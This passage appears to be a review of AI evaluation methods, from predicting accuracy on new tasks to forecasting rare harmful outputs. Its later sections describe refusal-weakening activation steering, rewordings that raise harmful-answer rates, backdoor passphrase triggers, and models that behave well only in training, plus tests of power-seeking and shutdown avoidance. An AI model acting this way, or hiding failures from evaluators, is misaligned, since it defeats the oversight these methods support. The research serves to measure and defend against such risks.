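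The information in CLIP's output accounts for only part of the improvement. When Li and colleagues replaced that output with random probabilities, the average error was 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. Treating CLIP's predictions as correct and scoring the first model against them gave an error of 10.3 points.

The study also shows that the ranking of methods depends on the set-up. On handwritten digits, ATC was off by 10 to 14 points and average confidence by only 2, whereas Garg and colleagues had found errors of 2 to 4 points for ATC and 15 for average confidence. The two teams used different networks, and Li and colleagues also included networks from earlier stages of training.

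By comparison, labelling 100 random inputs from the new setting estimates accuracy with an average error of at most about 4 points, whatever the shift. Methods that don't need labels are more useful when labels take months to arrive, as with some diagnoses, or when there are too many settings to label a sample from each.

### Language models and free-form answers

The confidence methods apply directly when a language model chooses from a fixed list, as in a multiple-choice test, because it gives each option a probability. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained for a single classification task. For one that detects toxic online comments, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 11.0 for average confidence. On the two text datasets in ODP-Bench, ATC and agreement ranked models well, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. A chatbot's threshold may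 need resetting with each new version, since further training after the base stage can affect calibration.

Free-form answers are harder because there is no list of classes. "In 1945" and "The war ended in 1945" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between these and many other wordings. Longer answers also have lower probabilities, even when they are right, so a threshold on the probability of the exact text would mostly separate short answers from long ones.

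For questions with short answers, an evaluator could ask the model the same question ten times, group answers with the same meaning, and use the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If seven of the ten answers are 1945, the confidence is 0.7. The evaluator can then apply ATC as before. This requires a reliable way to decide which answers match. A model that gives the same false answer all ten times would also have a confidence of 1.

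Even that is not possible for an essay or a long report, since two excellent ones may share almost no sentences. Agreement on the line and the disagreement limits have the same problem, because they need a definition of when two models disagree. Mishra and Liu leave language models to future work for this reason, and note that such work would also need a new definition of overlap between old and new inputs. If every difference in wording counted as disagreement, a critic could disagree with the model on every new prompt just by rephrasing its answers, and the limit on error would be close to 100%.

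## Predicting success on a single new task, from 2022

Estimates based on confidence or agreement describe a whole set of inputs. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for one request needs the chance of success on that request, which can be far from the average. In 2022 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed training a second model, an *assessor*, to predict this chance. An assessor can make its prediction before the first model answers, so a company could use it to send risky requests to a stronger model or a person. Because it learns from graded answers, it also works for essays and other free-form output that someone can grade.

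Building an assessor takes three steps:

1. Run the model under study on many questions and grade each answer.
2. Describe each question, either by its text or by a few numbers.
3. Train the assessor to predict the grade from the description.

The usual measure of an assessor is its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the running example of 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, an assessor that can only tell easy items from hard ones gives the easy ones a 98% chance of success and the hard ones 58%. Its AUROC is 0.86, counting ties as half. In a new setting where every input is hard, it gives them all the same chance of success, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

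AUROC differs from accuracy. A predictor that always predicts success would be right on 90% of the items in the example, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Exam designers have a much older method for predicting individual answers. *Item response theory* (IRT) gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. In its simplest form,

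P(right answer) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If the ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units below, the chance is 12%. These chances follow a *logistic* curve, which has nearly the same shape as the bell-curve formula that Recht and colleagues used to explain why accuracies on two test sets fall on a line. Fuller versions of the model add a slope for each question and a minimum chance for questions that people can guess.

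To apply IRT to AI, researchers put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. They then find the model abilities and question difficulties that make those results most probable. A question's difficulty affects only the results in its own column. A new question has no column, so every possible difficulty fits the data equally well, and a model's probability of answering correctly could be anything between 0 and 100%. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out that classical IRT therefore can't predict results on questions nobody has answered.

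A 1973 extension, the linear logistic test model, gets around this by calculating the difficulty from features of the question:

b = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d is the amount of something the question requires, such as steps of arithmetic, and each w is a weight fitted to questions with known results. An evaluator can then calculate b for a new question from its features alone. Like back-off in word models, this fills a gap with data from related cases. But the method gives each test taker a single ability, so it can't represent a model that is strong in chemistry and weak in logic.

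### Eighteen scales for what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues replaced the single ability with 18. Their method, ADeLe, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, a year after the preprint. It rates each question's demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is, which helps to allow for contamination, and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

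Each scale runs from 0 to 5+ and has a rubric, a written description of every level with three examples. The levels are logarithmic. At level 3, a group of 1,000 (10³) people should have about a 95% chance of including at least one who gets the question right, which means that about 3 in every 1,000 people would get it right. At level 4, about 3 in every 10,000 would.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, scoring 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions.

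A model's ability on one scale is estimated from the questions at each level of that scale, excluding any that have a higher level on another scale. A falling logistic curve is fitted to the share of questions the model gets right at each level, and the ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

For example, Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The model's average accuracy on the questions used to estimate that ability was 62%. If a test maker repeated the 699 questions at level 5 many times, the average would fall below 40%, but the model's success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

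Abilities above 5 are extrapolations. The strongest models still got many level-5 questions right, so the data do not show where their success rate falls to half. Zhou and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that success reaches zero at level 20, and give that assumption half the total weight in the fit.

A model's abilities and a question's demands can give a rough prediction of success without training an assessor. If a model has abilities of 5 and 3 on two scales and a question is at level 4 on both, the logistic formula gives chances of 73% and 27%. Their geometric mean is 44%, below the ordinary average of 50%, because it gives more weight to the lower chance. This is appropriate because one weak ability can be enough to cause a failure. Across all the scales, this method had an average AUROC of 0.74, and a variant using a mean between the geometric and ordinary ones reached 0.76.

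### Withholding tasks and whole benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues got better predictions from a trained assessor. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the 19 numbers for each question. They compared it with two assessors that use the question's text. One uses the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

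They tested the assessors on new questions from known tasks, on tasks withheld from training, and on whole benchmarks withheld from training. The table gives the average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate models. The last row is for an assessor that uses only GPT-4o's 1-to-5 rating of each question's difficulty.

| What the assessor uses | Known tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
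|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The figures for the demand numbers are the same in the preprint and the *Nature* version, to two decimal places.

The embeddings probably did well on known tasks because they reveal which benchmark a question comes from, and some benchmarks are much easier than others. That doesn't help with a benchmark the assessor has never seen. The embeddings were GloVe, an old type, so the 0.48 doesn't show that newer embeddings would fail.

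The demand-based assessor matched the fine-tuned model on known tasks and did better on withheld ones. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* calls the gain in AUROC marginal and the gain in calibration larger. On withheld tasks, the demand-based assessor's probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model. Calibration matters to an evaluator who adds up the predictions to estimate the overall score on a new task.

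On withheld benchmarks, a single difficulty rating predicted success about as well as the fine-tuned model and scored within 0.05 of the 19 demand numbers. General difficulty therefore seems to be much of what carries over to a new benchmark. The specific abilities a task requires matter more when the assessor has already seen similar tasks.

Some of the signal has little to do with ability. An assessor given only a question's unusualness, length and guessability scored 0.74 on known tasks and 0.64 on withheld benchmarks.

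The demand-based assessor's AUROC on withheld benchmarks also varied widely between models. For GPT-4o, it was 0.83, down from 0.88 on known tasks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it was 0.71, down from 0.85. When Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o to rate the questions, the overall average on withheld benchmarks barely changed, but the figure for o1 fell to 0.67.

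Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. First, 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, so a withheld benchmark can contain combinations the assessor has never seen. They expect broader training data to make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for known tasks, but they have not tested this. Second, the collection has too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail.

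The second explanation can't account for the whole drop, because the same shortage of hard questions affected the test on known tasks, where the AUROC for o1 was 0.85. The shortage has probably worsened since, because today's much stronger models would fail even fewer of these questions than o1 did. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+.

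Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the results as about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That number is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not an accuracy and was measured on new questions from known tasks.

One advantage of fixed rubrics is that a model's ability scores do not depend on which other models took the test. In IRT, adding new models can change the scale for all of them. The ADeLe Team applies this criticism to Epoch AI's capability index, which uses IRT to put models and benchmarks on one scale. It also notes that one study found three abilities underlying language models' scores and another found only one, largely because they looked at different models and tests. A weakness of fixed rubrics is that people have to decide in advance which abilities matter.

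### Learning the scales from the questions

An alternative is to let a statistical model find the relevant features in the text. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, combine IRT with text embeddings in a method called C-MIRT. For model i and question j,

P(right answer) = 1/(1 + e^(−(αᵢ + uᵢ · φ(eⱼ))))

Here eⱼ is the embedding of the question's text, and φ is a neural network that turns it into a short list of features. The list uᵢ records how much each feature helps or hurts the model, and αᵢ sets the model's general success rate. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Once φ has been trained on questions with known results, the formula gives a probability of success for any new question.

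Shang and colleagues tested this on 11 collections of questions, which they call scenarios, such as mathematics and facts from Wikipedia. They trained the method on one scenario at a time and measured how well it ranked models on a given question and how well it ranked questions for a given model. Within a scenario, it did well at both. On a new scenario, it kept some of its ability to rank models, but its AUROC for ranking questions was much closer to 0.5.

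The difference makes sense because a model that is better at one subject is often better at others, so a rough estimate of each model's general strength carries over. Someone who has already chosen a model needs the second ranking, which carried over poorly.

These results are also more favourable than an average would be, because they are the 90th percentile of the AUROCs. About nine in ten models had a lower value. The method did not consistently rank models better than a simpler regression on the same embeddings. Shang and colleagues say such predictions should not replace direct testing on representative data.

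ADeLe's results on withheld benchmarks look much better than C-MIRT's, but the ADeLe assessor learned from all the benchmarks that were not withheld, while C-MIRT learned from a single scenario. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same questions with the same training data.

### A model's rating of its own chances

The simplest source of a prediction is the model itself. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, their chance of answering it correctly. Other researchers ask a model to state its confidence, or ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

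The difficulty ratings from ADeLe give a rough test of such judgements. GPT-4o's ratings of how hard each question was predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.77 on known tasks and 0.73 on withheld benchmarks. The demand-based assessor reached 0.88 and 0.83. The comparison somewhat favours the assessor because a five-point rating produces many ties. GPT-4o also rated how hard each question was in general, and might have answered differently if asked about its own chances of success.

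Zhou and colleagues cite two earlier results in favour of outside assessors. In one, an assessor predicted language models' success on more than 100 tasks better than the models' own confidence did. In the other, a small language model learned to predict the failures of a larger one well enough to reject nearly half of them in advance.

Self-ratings can be far too high even when they rank the questions correctly. The agents in OWE-Bench were also overconfident about their hidden scores. An evaluator can correct a constant error with graded examples, but the correction may not hold for a new kind of task.

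People are not a reliable alternative. In a test that Nicholas Carlini ran, people predicted whether GPT-4 would succeed only slightly better than chance.

### Scores predicted from a description

All these methods need the text of the new questions. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked how well a language model can predict a benchmark score before the benchmark exists. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers and described each test's task, data source and scoring method. They left out the test's name and all results, then asked other models to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

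Predictions by OpenAI's GPT-5 were off by 14.7 points on average for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 for results from 2025. Guessing the average score every time gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0. Seven doctoral students who made 20 predictions each were off by 19.6 points, about 2 points better than guessing the average for the same tests.

GPT-5 may have seen some of the published results in training. To reduce this risk, Park and colleagues also had it predict 79 results from papers so new that search engines had not yet indexed them. Its error on these was 15.0 points, so memory probably explains little of its success.

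An error of 15 points is large, since grading a model on eight random items from the finished benchmark would give an average error of at most about 14.5 points. The predictions are more useful for choosing what to build. When Park and colleagues compared parts of the same test under the same conditions, GPT-5 was much better than chance at predicting which part would have the higher score, especially when the real difference was large.

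Among the 100 largest errors, about a third came from predicting scores too close to random guessing. Another third came from underestimating how mistakes add up over several steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 60% of the time. In 22 cases, the prediction relied too much on the model's general ability carrying over to the task.

### A withheld language

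Predictions can be much more accurate when the new inputs differ from the old ones in a single, measurable way. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested this by translating 100 templates for grade-school maths problems into 15 languages and generating 20 versions of each translation, for 30,000 questions in total. The reasoning is the same in every language, so differences in accuracy come from the language.

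They then fitted a formula related to IRT. It predicts the log-odds of a right answer, log(P/(1 − P)), by adding up the effects of several features:

- the model's size, and whether it reasons at length before answering
- the amount of web text in the language
- how different the language's grammar is from that of English
- remaining differences between models, languages and problems

The amount of web text has a coefficient of 0.77 per standard deviation. If a model gets half of the problems right in one language, it should get about 68% right in an otherwise similar language with one standard deviation more text. An increase of one standard deviation in grammatical distance from English would lower the model's score from 50% to about 44%.

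Enevoldsen and colleagues tested the predictions by leaving out one language at a time, fitting the formula to the other 14 and predicting the results for the missing one. Predictions of a language's average accuracy across models were off by 3.2 points on average, and predictions of a single model's accuracy in that language were off by 6.0 points. Simple guesses based on averages would have been off by about 8.6 and 9.8 points, respectively. Some of the error comes from the measured scores, since 100 templates give a standard error of about 2.3 points.

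A few predictions were badly wrong. Apertus-70B, an open model, scored 23% in English, compared with the 75% predicted from its size and the features of English. Several large models also scored far below their predictions in Estonian. The features explained 92% of the differences between languages, but only 23% of the differences in how particular models performed in particular languages. An evaluator could therefore predict which languages are hard, but not which model would unexpectedly fail in one of them.

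Results from just ten templates in the new language reduced the error from 3.2 to 2.4 points for a language's average and from 6.0 to 4.2 points for a single model.

The study covers only simple maths and excludes the strongest commercial models. The formula's accuracy also depends on having the same problems in every language. The formula has no term for a change of task, so it does not fully account for a move from maths in English to medical advice in Estonian, which changes both the task and the language.

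*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a language model's success on one prediction task is a poor guide to its success on another built from the same dataset. Given the same survey records, a model may therefore be good at predicting people's incomes but bad at predicting who will move house.

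## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test, from 2024

A prediction that is off by three percentage points can still help someone choose a model for a new language, but it is useless for checking that a failure happens less than once in a million requests. The obvious test is to run many inputs and look for failures. Engineers worked out in the early 1990s how little it proves to find none. Since 2024, researchers have tried to learn more from the same number of tests by measuring how close a language model comes to failing.

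### What a run without failures proves

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent test inputs produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the rule of three given earlier. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million inputs therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4.7 million tests.

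In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft control. A common target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy of the software, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

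Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could avoid the wait by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six rounds of bug removal. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the failure rate implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

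Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%. An observer can be more confident than this only if they were more confident before the test. For example, to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must essentially have believed that already.

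In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that the immediate reason for the earlier paper was a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Other branches of engineering can avoid this problem by testing under extreme stress. An engineer who loads a bridge far beyond normal traffic, for example, can infer that it will carry normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this inference requires a measurable stress and a system that responds to it smoothly. Software usually meets neither condition, because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events.

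In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, used the same arithmetic to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a driverless car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the report. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), because telling two similar rates apart requires counting many deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary distances.

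Some statisticians object that developers already know something about a car before they put it on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a co-author of a Bayesian reply to Kalra and Paddock explains that the reply is about how much test driving can add to developers' existing confidence. For example, engineers might think there is a 90% chance that a car's death rate is half the human rate and a 10% chance that it is twice the human rate. About 46 million miles without a death would raise the 90% to 95%. If they started at 50%, they would need 180 million miles. Prior evidence can therefore shorten the test, but most of the conclusion then depends on that evidence.

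### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate failure rates far below 3/n without relying on prior confidence. Because real disasters are hard to count, they used a harmless substitute. They gave small language models random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), such as fragments of Python code or Spanish text, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token.

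They ran 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true rates, and chose target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found nothing.

Their more successful approach was *importance sampling*. The evaluator samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for this using the importance weights described earlier. For example, a failure might occur exactly when the input contains a certain word, which appears in one real input in a million. If the evaluator puts the word in one test input in ten, 1,000 tests will contain about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million.

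In practice, the evaluator doesn't know which inputs cause the failure. Wu and Hilton guided their search for these inputs with the model's gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the target token's score. If the search finds no failures, the estimate is zero.

Their other approach, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding a failure. One version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real cases yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

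Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the true rates of other target tokens, which an evaluator with a real model would not know.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test with a scoring rule that allows estimates of zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines activations tended to overestimate.

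They also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates variations of them, and repeats. If 10% of the activations pass each of seven steps, the estimate is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the older ones on two of the three models and tied for best on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations could do better because its errors were usually overestimates.

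These experiments used models with at most four layers, and each failure was a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could easily filter out a dangerous token, and that the failures people worry about usually involve long answers or sequences of actions.

### How close each query comes to failing

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, studied full-sized chatbots and more realistic failures. Their method starts from the fact that a chatbot's answers are partly random, so a query the chatbot refuses once may get a harmful answer on another try. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled response to it shows a given behaviour.

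An ordinary test records only whether each query produced the behaviour. Two queries that both got refusals look identical, even if one has an elicitation probability of 1% and the other has one in a billion. Measuring the probability can show an evaluator that the risk is rising gradually before any failure appears, much as an engineer can measure rising stress on a bridge before anything breaks.

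The forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the distribution expected in use and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries score at least as high as each one.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share on the other.
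5. For n queries in use, find the score on the line where the share is 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

The score rises with the probability and has no upper or lower limit, so the forecast can never go above 100% or below zero.

In a two-point example of the calculation, the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 0.001.

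| Share of queries | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |

Each time the share shrinks tenfold, the score rises by 0.29, which multiplies −log p by 0.75. The top 0.001% is the single highest of 100,000 queries. The developer should therefore expect the worst query in a deployment of that size to produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the worst of 1,000 test queries.

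Small errors in the measured probabilities change the forecast greatly. If the second measurement were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the final forecast would be 0.06, and if it were 0.0005, the forecast would be 0.006. Using ten points makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues warn that the forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a given level falls by a constant factor for each equal step up, so plotting the share on a logarithmic scale gives a straight line.

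The theory does not determine which of the three shapes the scores should follow. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel by analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls along a straight line on logarithmic scales as training increases, and picking the worst of more and more queries is also a form of optimisation. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it correct, so the case for the method depends mostly on how well it forecasts.

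### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

Jones and colleagues tested three forecasts:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour, with one answer sampled per query. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

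Aggregate risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to elicit a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.00001 probability of eliciting one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for harmful information about chemical or biological hazards on each of 19 topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the risk from larger sets, and compared their forecasts with those from a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for the few extreme ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

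| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In the wider set of experiments, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were that close. If that 72% and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of more than 1,000. A developer who makes a single forecast can't tell whether it is within a factor of ten.

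The direction of an error matters too, because an underestimate can make a dangerous model look safe. The straight line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate the risk.

For most of these results, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would give one fixed harmful sentence, or a key word in it, because they could calculate this without sampling any answers. A model could give the same information in many other words, so this measure can greatly underestimate how likely the model is to give that information.

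They therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting those that contained a key term. When the worst query was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. However, the possible range of errors was smaller in this experiment, because the lowest nonzero probability measurable with 100 samples is 1%.

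The method also worked on behaviour that no user was trying to cause. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

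Developers could also use the forecasts to plan how to search for failures. One experiment involved choosing between a cheap model that could write many test queries and a more expensive one that wrote fewer but better ones. Choosing by forecast identified the model that would find the worst query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

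### Measuring rare answers with a less safe copy

Sampling enough answers to measure small elicitation probabilities takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues showed how to measure them with fewer samples in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026). They first sent five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

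| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one most-likely answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When each model gave only one answer per request, the first two looked equally safe, and the results didn't show how often all four could eventually produce a harmful answer.

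To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers instead of the queries. They altered the model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse, sampled answers from this less safe version, and had another model judge which ones were harmful. With k answers, the estimate is

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

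Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is its probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. If half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each harmful one is 5,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 0.0001. An evaluator who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

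The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a million. If 10,000 ordinary samples contain no harmful answers, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Estimates can also be too low if the original model has a way of giving harmful answers that the altered one rarely uses, because the sample will probably miss those answers.

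The method needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most outside tests of commercial models. It also relies on the judge to recognise harm. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

The estimated risk also depended heavily on how a request was worded. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. When that model answered each request 100 times, 11% of a set of original requests got at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% when each request used its worst rewording. A developer who tests only one wording of each request can therefore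 badly underestimate the risk.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to forecast the risk from new queries. If a share F of queries have an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 99.9% of queries are below the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will be above it. F was measured on 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the formula gave a good forecast for the other 70%.

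This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves, because the split was random and nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. The formula also uses only the observed shares, so if no test query exceeds a threshold, F is 100% and the forecast risk is zero, however many queries follow. The straight line can extrapolate past the highest observed probability. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve it by replacing the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly used.

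### Bends in the tail, hidden triggers and changing queries

Extrapolating along a straight line assumes that the most dangerous queries in use are more extreme versions of the most dangerous queries in the test. In the sampling experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues found that many but not all of the tails were roughly straight.

A rare kind of query can break the linear trend behind the forecast without appearing in the test. In the earlier example, the forecast for 100,000 queries was 0.02. If one query in 50,000 is written in an unusual format that makes the model comply 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these. Its ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast would stay at 0.02, even though the deployment would probably include about two queries with a 0.9 probability of compliance. The developer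 could estimate the missing mass to learn how often new kinds of query will appear, but not how the model will respond to them.

In the extreme case, someone could train a model with a hidden trigger, so that it behaves well unless the input contains a particular passphrase. Queries close to the passphrase would then have no higher an elicitation probability than any others, so there would be no trend to extrapolate. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in 1993, when they observed that software fails on specific combinations of events and not under gradually increasing stress.

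Wu and Hilton discuss a related danger, a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or real use and behaves well only in training. They suggest estimating the probability that such a model causes a catastrophe on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some chance of occurring. That probability could be far smaller than one in a billion, the lowest in their experiments. If the trigger is a specific sequence of ten tokens and each test token is chosen at random from 50,000, the chance of producing the sequence in one try is about 1 in 10⁴⁷.

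Searching for the trigger would be hopeless at such odds, but in principle an evaluator might not have to find it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but it is easy to estimate how often the code appears, because the outputs behave like random numbers. Activation extrapolation is an attempt to reason about language models in a similar way, from their internal workings, but so far it has worked only on very small models and simple outputs.

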